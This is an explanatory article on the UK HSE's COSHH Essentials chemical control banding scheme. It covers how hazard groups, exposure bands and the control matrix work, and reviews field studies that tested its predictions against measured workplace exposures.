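HSE considered teaching firms to set their own limits, but people who didn't understand the official limits were unlikely to manage that. According to HSE's summary of the research, small firms wanted someone to tell them what they did and did not need to do.

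Drug companies had already faced a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when their staff handled new and increasingly potent compounds about which little was known. *History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) describes how the companies sorted these compounds into five hazard categories and linked each to a set of controls, much as laboratories sort microorganisms into four biosafety levels. An early scheme for chemical plants matched four levels of cancer hazard to four levels of control.

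In these fixed tables, the controls depended only on the hazard. Zalk and Nelson credit HSE with a pivotal role in adding two factors, the amount of a chemical and its tendency to get into the air. This made the scheme a matrix, which small firms could use because both factors are easy to determine.

HSE released a draft for comment in summer 1998. Business Insurance's *HSE Releases Chemical Safety Guide* (1998) noted that it would not be legally enforceable. In its 1999 guide, HSE nevertheless told employers that following the guide would normally be enough to comply with the law. Russell and colleagues were more careful, explaining that the scheme is not a full risk assessment because employers must also consider matters such as health checks for workers.

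### The warnings on the label

The warnings now come from the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)*, first published in 2003. It classifies chemicals by type of hazard and standardises their labels and safety data sheets. Each warning is a numbered *hazard statement*, such as H332, "harmful if inhaled". The UN revises the system regularly, and CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* dates the latest edition to 12 September 2025.

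GHS labels carry general advice, such as wearing gloves, but the GHS does not prescribe workplace controls. Countries and employers decide on those, and COSHH Essentials is one way to do so.

### From hazard statements to a control approach

The method has four steps, which HSE sets out in its 2017 technical guide.

Step 1 sorts the chemical into a *hazard group*. Each group from A to D has a target range for the concentration in air. HSE regards exposure within this range as adequately controlled. If a chemical has several hazard statements, the most serious one determines its group.

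| Hazard group | Typical hazard statements | Target for dust (mg/m³) | Target for vapour (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irritates the skin or eyes; may cause drowsiness | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 |
| B | Harmful if swallowed, inhaled or in contact with skin | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 |
| C | Toxic by the same routes; severe burns; skin allergy; irritates the airways | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 |
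| D | Fatal by the same routes; suspected of causing cancer; may damage fertility or the unborn child | Below 0.01 | Below 0.5 |
| E | May cause cancer, genetic defects or asthma | None | None |

HSE's staff checked these ranges against exposure limits that experts had recently reviewed. But a chemical's group is only as reliable as its classification. The 1999 guide put every chemical without a more serious warning in group A, so an untested chemical could be in the same group as one that tests had shown to be mild.

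**Step 2** combines the amount used with how easily the chemical gets into the air, and assigns an *exposure predictor band* from 1 to 4. Users judge dustiness by eye. Pellets that do not break up have low dustiness, soap powder has medium, and cement has high. For liquids at room temperature, volatility is low if the boiling point is above 150 °C, high if it is 50 °C or less, and medium in between.

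| Band | Solids | Liquids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grams, low or medium dustiness | Millilitres, low volatility |
| 2 | Grams, high dustiness; kilograms or tonnes, low dustiness | Millilitres, medium or high volatility; litres or cubic metres, low volatility |
| 3 | Kilograms, medium or high dustiness | Litres, medium or high volatility; cubic metres, medium volatility |
| 4 | Tonnes, medium or high dustiness | Cubic metres, high volatility |

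**Step 3** predicts the exposure under each control approach. Approach 1 is good general ventilation. Approach 2 is engineering control, usually local extraction, which HSE assumes reduces exposure tenfold compared with general ventilation. Approach 3 is containment, which HSE assumes reduces it a hundredfold. The table gives the predictions for vapour, in parts per million.

| Band | General ventilation | Engineering control | Containment |
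|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 50 to 500 | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 4 | Above 500 | 5 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |

In **step 4**, the employer compares the predictions with the target from step 1 and uses the first approach that brings exposure within the target range or below it. If even containment is not enough, the employer uses approach 4, which means getting expert advice.

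A working group made the predictions using its professional judgement. HSE then compared them with published measurements where it could find any, and relied on peer review where it could not. Later studies have compared them with measurements from many more workplaces.

### The final matrix

Employers do not have to do these calculations, because HSE published the results as a look-up table. The numbers are control approaches.

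| Hazard group | Amount | Low dustiness or volatility | Medium volatility | Medium dustiness | High dustiness or volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | Large | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Medium | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Large | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Medium | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Large | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
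| D | Small | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Medium | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | Large | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | Any | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Small means grams or millilitres, medium means kilograms or litres, and large means tonnes or cubic metres.

The scheme works in steps of about ten. Moving up a hazard group divides the target by ten, moving up an exposure band multiplies the predicted exposure by about ten, and moving up a control approach divides it by ten again. For groups A to D, nearly the whole table therefore reduces to a single sum:

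control approach = hazard group (A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, D = 4) + exposure band − 3

Results below 1 count as 1, and results above 4 count as 4. This formula gives the right answer for 46 of the 48 entries.

The two exceptions are entries that HSE adjusted by hand. For litres of a highly volatile liquid in group A, the calculation gave general ventilation, but validation tests showed that extraction (approach 2) was needed. Fine powders share that column of the table, so kilograms of a dusty group A solid also moved up to approach 2, although the tests concerned liquids. For cubic metres of a medium-volatility liquid in group C, HSE raised the requirement from containment to expert advice as a precaution.

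HSE also describes the move from extraction to containment for the open vat of solvent, which is in group B, as a precaution. It looks more like the correction of an error, because a tenfold reduction by extraction from more than 500 parts per million still leaves more than 50, the top of group B's target range.

### Toluene and ethyl acetate

Toluene and ethyl acetate are common solvents in paints and glues. Toluene boils at 111 °C and ethyl acetate at 77 °C, so both have medium volatility at room temperature.

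Toluene's EU classification includes H361, "suspected of damaging fertility or the unborn child", which puts it in group D. It also includes H373, for possible organ damage from repeated exposure, which alone would put it in group C. Ethyl acetate's health warnings, for eye irritation, drowsiness and dry skin, are all in group A.

| | Toluene, litres | Toluene, millilitres | Ethyl acetate, litres |
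|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard group | D | D | A |
| Exposure band | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Target (parts per million) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 50 to 500 |
| Predicted with general ventilation | 50 to 500 | 5 to 50 | 50 to 500 |
| Predicted with engineering control | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 | 5 to 50 |
| Predicted with containment | 0.5 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Control approach | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A workshop that uses litres of toluene needs an expert, while one that uses litres of ethyl acetate needs only good general ventilation. The predicted exposures are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the hazard group. HSE suggests using the scheme to compare substitutes in this way. The scheme covers only health, though, and both solvents are highly flammable.

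If the workshop warms the ethyl acetate, its hazard group stays the same but its volatility changes. HSE counts a liquid as highly volatile if its boiling point is no more than twice the process temperature plus 10 °C. At 34 °C that cut-off is 78 °C, just above ethyl acetate's boiling point, so the workshop needs approach 2.

The result for toluene seems very strict. Britain's legal limit for toluene is 50 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, which is at least a hundred times the scheme's target. According to the scheme's predictions, extraction alone would keep exposure from litres of toluene at or below the legal limit.

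The discrepancy arises because H361 identifies the type of harm but not the dose that causes it, so every chemical with that statement gets the same target, however potent it is. This is reasonable when the label is the only information available, but an employer with a well-supported exposure limit has better information and should probably use it. Sending the workshop to an expert at least gives someone a chance to notice the discrepancy.

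### Groups E and S

Group E mostly covers effects for which HSE cannot identify a safe level, so it has no target range. The matrix gives every group E chemical the same result, whether the amount is a gram or a tonne.

Approaches 1 to 3 are also sets of equipment and working practices, whereas under approach 4 the employer consults an expert who chooses the measures. The expert might recommend a sealed process, a different chemical or, as with toluene, ordinary extraction with regular air sampling. An inspector who knows only that a job is approach 4 therefore cannot tell what protection the workers have. A small firm may also do nothing because it cannot easily find or afford an expert. HSE foresaw this in 1999 and told employers, "Don't give up at this point!"

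Group S, which is used in addition to groups A to E, covers chemicals that harm the skin or eyes, or harm the body after passing through the skin. Toluene irritates the skin and ethyl acetate irritates the eyes, so both belong to group S as well as to their main groups. The employer keeps the control approach the matrix gives and adds measures to prevent contact, such as suitable gloves.

Keeping S separate avoids a mistake that a single scale would invite, which is choosing a control that doesn't match the route of exposure. Better ventilation does little for a worker whose hands are in the solvent, and gloves don't reduce the vapour the worker breathes. The separation is incomplete, however, because statements about skin contact also count towards groups A to D. A liquid that is fatal in contact with skin but gives off little vapour is still in group D, so the scheme may require stricter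 control of the air than the vapour warrants.

### The 15-minute rule

If a task takes less than 15 minutes a day in total, the control approach drops by one step, from 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Someone who uses millilitres of toluene for ten minutes a day can work with extraction instead of containment. Approach 4 does not change, so working with litres of toluene still requires an expert.

HSE's justification is that many exposure limits are averages over an eight-hour day. Dropping one approach should raise exposure about tenfold while the task lasts. If a worker breathes ten times the limit for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the day:

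10 × 15 minutes ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 0.3 of the limit

This works for harm that depends on the total dose. It is less convincing for effects that a short peak can cause, such as dizziness or irritated airways, because clean air later in the day does not undo them.

HSE's advisory committee also considered cost. It judged strict controls less "reasonably practicable" for short tasks than for prolonged ones, and allowed for this in the rule linking hazard groups to controls, without changing the hazard groups.

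### What the employer receives

The number from the matrix leads to *control guidance sheets*, short instructions for tasks such as weighing powder or emptying drums. There were about 60 sheets at the start and, by Zalk and Nelson's count, about 300 in 2008. The 1999 guide uses the example of an imaginary lacquer maker that adds 50 to 100 litres of a group C liquid to a warm reactor. The result from the matrix is containment, and the firm follows the sheets by buying a drum pump, training its staff to use it and arranging a yearly examination of the reactor.

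HSE told employers to follow all the advice on a sheet because the measures work together. Topping (2001) describes the scheme as taking users straight from hazard and exposure to benchmark standards of good practice.

The scheme generally depends on a supplier's label and does not cover some important hazards: gases, pesticides, medicines, and dust and fumes that the work itself creates, such as wood dust and welding fume. HSE has written separate sheets for some of these. Spraying puts far more liquid into the air than boiling points predict, and where no specific sheet exists, HSE advises a stricter approach than the matrix gives.

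In guidance to its inspectors, HSE said it was confident that the advice would lead to adequate control "in the vast majority of situations". It based this on peer review and on trials with small firms. The firms were testing whether the guide was usable, which does not show whether following it kept vapour in the air low enough.

### When the hazard classes change

The matrix takes its hazard classes from rules set by others, so its results can change even if HSE does nothing. For example, when HSE published the scheme, the only health warning in toluene's EU classification was that it was harmful by inhalation. This put toluene in group B, and using litres of it required approach 2. In 2004 the EU added a warning about possible harm to the unborn child, which moved toluene to group D and the same use to approach 4, although neither the matrix nor the workshop had changed.

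This is how the scheme should respond to new evidence about a hazard, but the employer has to notice the change. Sevron, which sells COSHH software, points out that an assessment based on an outdated classification is no longer legally adequate, and gives 15 August 2026 as the British deadline for one set of revised classifications.

A change to the labelling system itself takes more work. The original scheme used the EU's risk phrases, such as R20 for "harmful by inhalation". The EU replaced these with the GHS hazard statements, which HSE's online tool adopted in 2015, according to Cleaning Matters' *New COSHH essentials e-tool launched* (2015). HSE had to assign every new statement to a group but could leave the control approaches and the matrix unchanged. The 2017 guide reprints the table from 1999.

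New kinds of hazard are harder to fit into the scheme. In 2023 the EU added classes that the GHS did not have, including one for *endocrine disruptors*, which interfere with hormones. The rules apply to new substances from May 2025 and to substances already on the market from November 2026. The other new classes concern the environment or substances that persist in it, and are largely irrelevant to a scheme for workers' health.

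HSE's 2017 list has no group for the new endocrine statements. If an employer applied the original default, a chemical with no other health warning would go into group A and get the mildest controls, even though its label warns of a serious hazard. Many endocrine disruptors also have a warning about fertility or the unborn child, which puts them in group D anyway, so the gap matters most for those without one.

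Adding the statement to group D would be simple, but it would imply that exposure below 0.5 parts per million of vapour is adequately controlled. Scientists disagree about whether endocrine disruptors have a safe level, and if there is none, group E would be more consistent. Someone has to choose the group before the matrix can use the new class. Until then, an unrecognised statement should lead to expert advice, not to group A.

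Britain has had its own classification rules since leaving the EU, so the same chemical may have different warnings in Britain and the EU. HSE (2025) consulted on changes to the British rules and published its response in February 2026. In April 2025 HSE's web page directed employers to an online tool that worked through the four steps. By June 2026 the page listed guidance sheets by industry and did not mention the tool, but this does not prove that HSE has withdrawn it.

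### German and American relatives

Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health developed its own scheme, the EMKG, from the British one. It also uses hazard statements, amounts and volatility or dustiness, but if a chemical has an official exposure limit, an employer can use that to choose the hazard group. For toluene, the limit would lead to a much less strict group than H361 does. The EMKG grades skin contact by how much skin is exposed and for how long, while COSHH Essentials only marks the chemical as group S.

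In the United States, NIOSH developed *occupational exposure banding*, which assigns a chemical to a band from A to E according to its hazard and leaves the choice of controls to the employer. Each band has its own range of concentrations. Mercer's *Battle of the Bands* describes three tiers, used according to the data and expertise available. Tier 1 uses hazard statements, tier 2 scores the evidence for nine kinds of health effect, and tier 3 is a full review by a specialist that may take months or years.

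Tier 1 can assign only bands C, D and E. Someone with a good knowledge of toxicology has to look at more evidence before assigning A or B. NIOSH treats missing data in the opposite way to the 1999 British guide, and its approach is safer because a chemical cannot get a mild rating just for being unstudied. But a small firm with a fairly harmless product has to pay for an expert or accept a stricter band than the product needs.

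NIOSH compared its bands with existing limits for 606 chemicals. The tier 1 band was at least as strict as the limit for 91% of them and too lenient for the other 55 or so. A similar assessment of tier 2 gave 98%. Because the measure counts an excessively strict band as a success, a scheme that put every chemical in band E would score very well. The comparison is therefore a useful check on whether the bands protect workers, but not on whether they are proportionate.

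## Control banding tested against measured workplace exposures, 2003 to 2026

Workers who mixed batches of paint at a factory in the American Midwest in 2005 typically breathed 1.6 parts per million (ppm) of toluene over a shift. COSHH Essentials predicts 50 to 500 ppm for that job with general ventilation, which is at least 30 times too high. Its target for toluene is below 0.5 ppm, so the workers' exposure was about three times the target, but only 8% of the strictest official limit used for comparison in *Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals* (Lee, Slaven and colleagues, 2011).

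Someone could cite this one result to show that control banding is too cautious, too lax or about right. The published studies disagree for much the same reason, because they test different parts of the method:

- whether a chemical's hazard group matches how harmful it is
- whether the scheme predicts how much of the chemical gets into the air
- whether the recommended control brings exposure down to the target
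- whether different people who assess the same job get the same answer.

### Hazard groups

HSE originally checked the target ranges against British exposure limits for 111 substances. Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah (2017), in *An Assessment of the Robustness of the COSHH-Essentials*, repeated the comparison with 850 substances and limits from nine bodies around the world, and concluded that the ranges remain valid. Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah had helped develop the scheme's advice on respirators, so he was not disinterested, but the sample is large and most of the limits came from organisations with no stake in the result.

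This comparison is possible only for the minority of substances that have an exposure limit. These also tend to be the substances that toxicologists have studied most, so their labels are probably more accurate than average.

Labels can be wrong. Zalk and Nelson describe a study by Rudén and Hansson that compared the EU's classifications of 992 substances for poisoning by mouth with the results of tests on rats. The official class was too mild for 15% and too severe for 8%. In COSHH Essentials, a chemical labelled "harmful" when it should be labelled "toxic" goes in hazard group B instead of C, which makes its target exposure ten times too high.

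Sometimes there is no usable label. Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, looked up 19 powders and similar materials in a British official database and found warnings for only four. They found or worked out warnings for most of the others after a good deal of searching, including in toxicological databases. They put two poorly described materials in group A because nothing suggested another group. A small firm would probably stop searching sooner and put more materials in group A.

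The safety margin may be modest even when the label is correct. Zalk and Nelson also report a calculation by the same two researchers, who divided the threshold doses for harm in toxicity studies by the top of each target range. For vapours, this ratio was below 100 in groups B and C and below 250 in group D. The two researchers thought it should be 1,000 to 10,000 for chemicals that cause serious damage through prolonged inhalation.

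This is consistent with the comparison with 850 substances. Exposure limits for workers generally allow more risk than limits for the public, so a target can match the official limits and still leave a small margin. The margin is larger for dusts. The top of group B's range is 1 mg/m³ for dust and 50 ppm for vapour, which is about 190 mg/m³ for a vapour as heavy as toluene.

At the paint factory, the scheme recommended expert advice for the whole mixture because toluene carried a group D warning. Styrene had the same American guideline limit, 20 ppm, but the European classification of the time listed it only as "harmful by inhalation", which put it in group B. If the factory had used styrene instead, the scheme would have recommended extraction rather than expert advice.

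The online version of the scheme was supposed to let users move some chemicals from group D to C when good studies showed harm only at higher doses. Lee and colleagues judged that toluene barely qualified. The website did not allow the change because toluene also had warnings about skin irritation and organ damage, neither of which belongs in group D.

### Predicted exposure

Tischer and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published the first large independent test of control banding in 2003. Zalk and Nelson count 958 measurements in it, 732 for liquids and 226 for solids, mostly from the institute's own workplace visits over about ten years. More than 95% came from samplers that workers wore, usually for one to four hours during a particular task. The researchers used only cases where old reports made it reasonably clear which control was in place.

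Most measurements were within the predicted ranges. The main exceptions came from workers using small amounts of varnish, solvent or adhesive with general ventilation, where Jones and Nicas report that 5 to 22% of samples exceeded the predicted range. For kilogram amounts of powder handled under local extraction, 5 to 7% of samples exceeded it.

COSHH Essentials failed with small amounts because it accounts for the amount of liquid and its boiling point but not the area it covers. A few millilitres of solvent evaporate slowly in a flask but within minutes when spread over a table top. The German data also included very few cases involving millilitres or tonnes, so most of the good agreement is for litres and kilograms.

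Two smaller studies also had favourable results, according to Lee and colleagues. Hashimoto and colleagues (2007) found good agreement at 12 workplaces of a Japanese petroleum company. In their own 2009 study of three solvents in a small printing plant, Lee and colleagues found that the scheme worked well for both short tasks and full shifts.

Their results at the paint factory were more mixed. Once a month for six months, they measured five solvents over full shifts, taking 24 samples from workers making batches of paint and 18 from workers washing buckets. The batch-makers worked partly with closed vessels and partly with general ventilation, so the researchers compared the results with the predictions for both.

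| Solvent | Boiling point | Litres per shift | Typical exposure (ppm) | Predicted, general ventilation (ppm) | Predicted, containment (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | 56 °C | 391 | 35.1 | 50 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Methyl ethyl ketone | 79 °C | 471 | 4.9 | 50 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Toluene | 111 °C | 15 | 1.6 | 50 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Ethylbenzene | 136 °C | 870 | 0.8 | 50 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |
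| Xylenes | 138 °C | 859 | 0.6 | 50 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |

The scheme predicts the same exposure for all five solvents because it treats them all as medium volatility and anything from 2.5 to 1,000 litres as a medium amount. The measured exposures differ by a factor of nearly 60. If the job is classed as general ventilation, the prediction is much too high for four of the solvents. If it is classed as containment, the prediction fits those four but is much too low for acetone.

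Bucket-washing was the riskier job for acetone, partly because workers had to mop out wet buckets by hand. Lee and colleagues estimated that exposure would exceed the 500 ppm limit in about 18% of shifts, before allowing for respirators. For acetone alone, in the amount used, the scheme requires only general ventilation if volatility is medium, but extraction if it is high. Acetone was so close to the boundary between medium and high that the researchers had to choose, and they chose medium.

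Kimbrough, Oestenstad and Beasley (2020), in *Evaluation of the exposure prediction component*, compared the paper version's predictions with 757 measurements from NIOSH reports. They divided the workers into 94 groups with similar exposure. The scheme vastly overestimated low exposures to vapour, and the overestimate grew as the amounts and other inputs increased. Kimbrough and colleagues attributed this to interactions between several parts of the model, including its tenfold steps and volatility bands.

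Most of the measurements were of low vapour exposures, and Kimbrough and colleagues limit their conclusion to these. They also sorted the groups by measured exposure, which tends to exaggerate this kind of error, because any imperfect prediction will look too high for the workplaces with the lowest measurements and too low for those with the highest. Sorting could explain part of the error, but probably not all of it, since they describe it as vast.

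### European exposure models

Several European tools estimate a concentration instead of only choosing a control. Companies use them to show that they can handle chemicals safely under the EU's REACH regulation. The ETEAM project (Evaluation of Tier 1 Exposure Assessment Models) tested the simpler tools, including the EMKG-Expo-Tool, which descends from COSHH Essentials. BAuA, the German institute that maintains the EMKG-Expo-Tool, says these simpler tools should be easy for many kinds of people to use and should err towards overestimating exposure.

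Later studies found that not all of the tools are cautious enough. *8th International Control Banding Workshop* (Heussen and Cherrie, 2018) summarises results that Emily Lee of NIOSH presented on three of them. ECETOC TRA, one of the simple tools, did not seem cautious enough. The Advanced REACH Tool (ART), which needs much more information, underestimated exposure for all but the least volatile liquids. Stoffenmanager was more consistent and suitably cautious.

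A study in Taiwan found that Stoffenmanager overestimated low solvent exposures and underestimated high ones. With its default setting, which estimates the level that 90% of exposures would stay below, it overestimated exposure in every situation. This cautious setting eliminated the underestimates of high exposures but made the overestimates of low exposures larger.

Heussen works for Cosanta, the company behind Stoffenmanager, and presented the tool's validation at the same workshop. He called the tool robust on the basis of about 6,300 measurements, except for spraying liquids of low volatility. Workshop participants also heard that a banding tool for nanomaterials had agreed with measurements in all 30 operations tested at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but this was a single laboratory with its own safety specialists.

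Some scientists want to replace such tools with more complex physical models. *Exposure Models for REACH and Occupational Safety and Health Regulations* defends the accepted tools as the most robust choice for practitioners. ART's results partly support that position, because the extra detail did not prevent underestimates. The results do not support using the simple tools without measurements, and Wouter Fransman of the Dutch research organisation TNO told the workshop that models should not replace good measurements.

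Kayser, Turczynowicz and Gaskin (2025), in *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, reviewed 32 methods for use in drug manufacturing. They recommended ART for professional hygienists, Stoffenmanager for safety staff with some chemical experience, and the online COSHH tool for engineers, managers and operators. They described the COSHH tool as extensively tested and highly conservative. They reviewed earlier work and tried selected tools on two example tasks, so the paper adds a recent opinion but no new air measurements.

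### The recommended control

Jones and Nicas published the most critical test of COSHH Essentials. They used 708 air measurements from NIOSH reports, mostly on requested investigations, between 1981 and 2002. These came from 34 sites where workers cleaned metal parts in hot solvent vapour (vapour degreasing) and 22 where they filled bags, mostly with powders. Jones and Nicas worked out each chemical's target range and counted two kinds of error.

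An *under-control error* is a measurement above the target range although some control was in place. An *over-control error* is a measurement within or below the range with no control in place, although the scheme recommends one for that job. Neither error was counted for jobs whose records did not show whether there was a control.

| | Vapour degreasing | Bag filling |
|---|---|---|
| Under-control errors | 139 of 179 (78%) | 76 of 159 (48%) |
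| Over-control errors | 102 of 167 (61%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

In degreasing jobs, the control in place was often not the one the scheme recommended, so the 78% figure is not the recommended control's failure rate. The paper gives enough detail to separate the degreasing results by recommended control and actual control. The table shows how many measurements were above the target.

| Scheme's recommendation | No extraction | Extraction at the rim of the tank | Containment |
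|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering control | 19 of 117 (16%) | 30 of 38 (79%) | No data |
| Expert advice | 46 of 50 (92%) | 105 of 117 (90%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Of the 139 under-control errors, 105 came from tanks that had extraction when the scheme called for an expert. Most of these involved solvents with a target below 0.5 ppm. The scheme predicts at least 5 ppm when litres of such a solvent are used with extraction, so it does not recommend extraction. An expert could have approved the arrangement, but Jones and Nicas acknowledge that some of these sites may never have consulted one. In bag filling, 75 of the 76 errors came from jobs that had extraction when the scheme called for containment or an expert.

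The 30 errors out of 38 are the best evidence against the scheme, because those tanks had roughly the kind of control it recommends. But tanks with the same recommendation and no extraction exceeded the target only 16% of the time. Extraction is unlikely to have made the air worse by itself, so the tanks probably differed in other ways. Firms may have put extraction on their largest or leakiest tanks, or the extraction may have worked badly.

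It is impossible to tell which from the records. In 22 of the 56 reports, it was unclear whether there was any extraction. A hood would count as a control in place even if its fan was broken, and NIOSH had recorded an acceptable airflow for only 4 of the 21 extraction systems.

The workplaces were not a random sample either. NIOSH investigators visited on days convenient to them and often tried to time visits to coincide with busy production or a suspected hazard. Unions had requested 39% of the investigations, and sites with more than 100 employees outnumbered smaller ones, although the scheme is meant for small firms. The 708 measurements also include a separate one for each solvent in a mixture, and many come from the same sites, so they amount to fewer than 708 independent observations.

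The error rates depend as much on the exposure benchmark as on the sample. When Jones and Nicas used US legal limits, or NIOSH's recommended limits where there were none, under-control errors fell to 9% for both degreasing and bag filling. Over-control errors rose to 96% for degreasing and 56% for bag filling. They warned against relying on the US limits because most of those for degreasing solvents had not changed in about 40 years. The high under-control error rate therefore comes partly from strict targets, which may be a better guide to health than the US limits.

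Several specialists replied that COSHH Essentials is an integrated tool, and that nobody should judge it on its exposure predictions alone. It gives employers practical instructions as well as a number. But if the instructions work, researchers should be able to measure a fall in exposure.

BAuA came closer to testing the instructions themselves. Martin Tischer told the 2018 workshop that the institute had checked its control guidance sheets for filling drums and for filling and emptying large containers with organic liquids. The German sheets use a framework based on the British one. The guidance was protective, but some workplaces did not comply, with extraction hoods in the wrong place or airflow too weak to capture all the vapour.

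HSE designed the scheme for firms without a ventilation engineer. If such firms often put the hood in the wrong place, the scheme is partly at fault, because their workers are unprotected even when its instructions are sound. BAuA responded by adding videos and a manual of good practice, which seems a better remedy than a stricter matrix.

### Agreement between users

*Training Health and Safety Committees to Use Control Banding* (Bracker, Morse and Simcox, 2009) describes a half-day workshop for 68 people from 34 workplaces in Connecticut. Ten of the workplaces later assessed at least one task with COSHH Essentials. A certified industrial hygienist from the research team then visited nine of them and independently assessed 21 of the same tasks.

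| Part of the assessment | Agreement with the hygienist |
|---|---|
| Warnings for the chemical | 67% |
| Hazard group | 90% |
| Amount | 86% |
| Volatility or dustiness | 90% |
| Final control approach | 81% |

The bands were broad enough that people often arrived at the same hazard group even when they mistakenly chose different warnings. They chose the same control approach for about 17 of the 21 tasks, which is good for beginners, but the other four or so would have had a different control.

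These users were probably better than average. They had volunteered for training, they could phone an expert for help with the warnings, and many of the teams included health and safety professionals. A small workshop owner who finds the guide online has none of these advantages.

Bracker and colleagues also checked whether the scheme's recommendations were sensible by comparing them with the hygienist's judgement. They excluded the 10 of 30 tasks for which the scheme recommended expert advice, because anything the hygienist suggested would count as expert advice. For the remaining 20, she agreed with the scheme on 15, thought it too strict on three and too lax on two. These were one person's judgements, made without measuring the air. Kayser and colleagues cite research in which such judgements were no more accurate than chance and tended to underestimate exposure.

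The individual disagreements are more informative than the totals. The scheme recommended a sealed glove box for some laboratory work with solvents, where the hygienist thought an ordinary fume hood was enough. It recommended too little control for a metalworking machine because it used the coolant's volatility to estimate exposure, but the machine was spraying the coolant into the air as a mist. HSE's separate advice for metalworking fluids was correct, but the user had to know to look for it.

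ETEAM also studied how much users of the European tools disagreed and advised the developers on improvements. The developers of MEASE, a tool for metals and inorganic substances, planned a guide to help users choose the right description of their process, and Cosanta offers training and reviewed user sessions for Stoffenmanager. Both efforts aim to make users' answers more consistent, which is sensible because two people who describe the same job differently can get different estimates even from an accurate model.

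Users can also disagree because they use different tools. By the 2018 workshop, Theo Scheffers had counted more than 40 schemes for turning warnings and similar data into hazard or exposure bands. He offered their developers a method for comparing and aligning the schemes, but found little or no interest.

*A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* (Aachimi, Marc and colleagues, 2023) describes Seirich, free French software with more than 30,000 users. Seirich multiplies a hazard score by an exposure score and ranks each task as moderate, high or very high priority. Existing ventilation lowers the exposure score, so the ranking shows where a firm should act next rather than how dangerous its products are.

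The researchers tried the method at a company that insulates house façades. It gave very high priority to an expanding foam that can cause asthma and to dust from sanding. A hygienist then recommended a substitute for the foam and respirators for the dust. The method can therefore produce a reasonable action plan, but the researchers did not measure the air before or after, so the example cannot show that workers' exposure fell. They also admit that the method assigns the lowest risk to any product without a health classification, including some powders that can damage the lungs.

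A scheme can be popular and easy to use without being accurate. Zalk and Nelson report an HSE telephone survey of 500 chemical purchasers about the paper version of COSHH Essentials. Only 5% found it difficult, and 75% had taken some action to control exposure. The most common action, reported by 67%, was checking that existing controls worked. Because extraction is often faulty, prompting these checks may be one of the scheme's most useful effects, but nobody verified the answers.

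### Too lax and too cautious

Critics are right that COSHH Essentials is too cautious for some jobs and too lax for others. The evidence that it is too cautious is strongest for vapours at low concentrations, where Kimbrough and colleagues have the most data. It is also too cautious about some solvents, such as toluene, that carry a serious warning but have a fairly high exposure limit. It is too lax in more specific situations.

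| Situation | Why the scheme may be too lax |
|---|---|
| Small amounts of solvent or glue spread over a surface | It ignores the area from which the liquid evaporates |
| Spraying, or machines that create mist | It judges liquids by boiling point |
| A volatile liquid near the edge of a band | It may give the same prediction as for a much less volatile one |
| A chemical without health warnings | It assumes low hazard, even if nobody has tested the chemical |
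| Poorly placed or weak extraction | It assumes a tenfold reduction |

An average over many jobs would hide these cases. If the scheme is ten times too strict for nine workers and ten times too lax for the tenth, it is cautious on average, but the tenth worker still gets ill. It is better to keep the general matrix unchanged and use specific guidance for the listed situations, as HSE already does for some of them, including metalworking fluids and many kinds of spraying.

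Jones and Nicas point out that unnecessary controls waste money and can reduce productivity. A small firm that has paid for an enclosure it did not need may also ignore the next recommendation. But an unnecessary hood does far less harm than the lack of a necessary one, so a moderate bias towards caution is reasonable for a method that people use without measurements.

The scheme is also hard to judge from the paint factory study. Lee and colleagues concluded that it had worked reasonably well, mainly because it recommended expert advice and the factory already employed two hygienists. Exposures were mostly low. The researchers divided each solvent's exposure by its limit and added the results, and the total averaged 0.25 for batch-making and 0.56 for bucket-washing, where 1 is the combined limit. But advice to ask an expert can hardly be wrong, so the result is better evidence about the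 hygienists than about the matrix.

### A decisive field trial

Jones and Nicas proposed a trial that would avoid most of the problems with old records. The owner of a small business and a trained hygienist would each apply COSHH Essentials to the same jobs, without seeing the other's answer. The researchers would measure exposure before anything changed and immediately give the results to the owner and the workers. Firms with exposures above the target would install the recommended control, and the researchers would measure again.

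This design would cover the scheme's predictions, controls and users in one study. The result would be harder to dispute if the researchers chose firms at random from a list of chemical users instead of waiting for complaints, tested whether each hood captures the vapour, and recorded separately the firms that installed the control properly, badly or not at all.

A comparison group would also help, because people may work more carefully when somebody is measuring the air. The researchers could randomly pick half of the firms whose exposures were already within legal limits to install the control immediately, and ask the rest to wait a few months. All firms above a legal limit should install it immediately.

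Zalk and Nelson report that in 2002 Hans Kromhout, a Dutch exposure scientist, criticised HSE for releasing the scheme without proper evaluation. He estimated that exposures over an eight-hour shift can vary from 3-fold to 4,000-fold. A single sample may therefore reveal little, so each worker would need several measurements. HSE's Michael Topping answered that the amount of monitoring Kromhout wanted would cost an "astronomical" sum.

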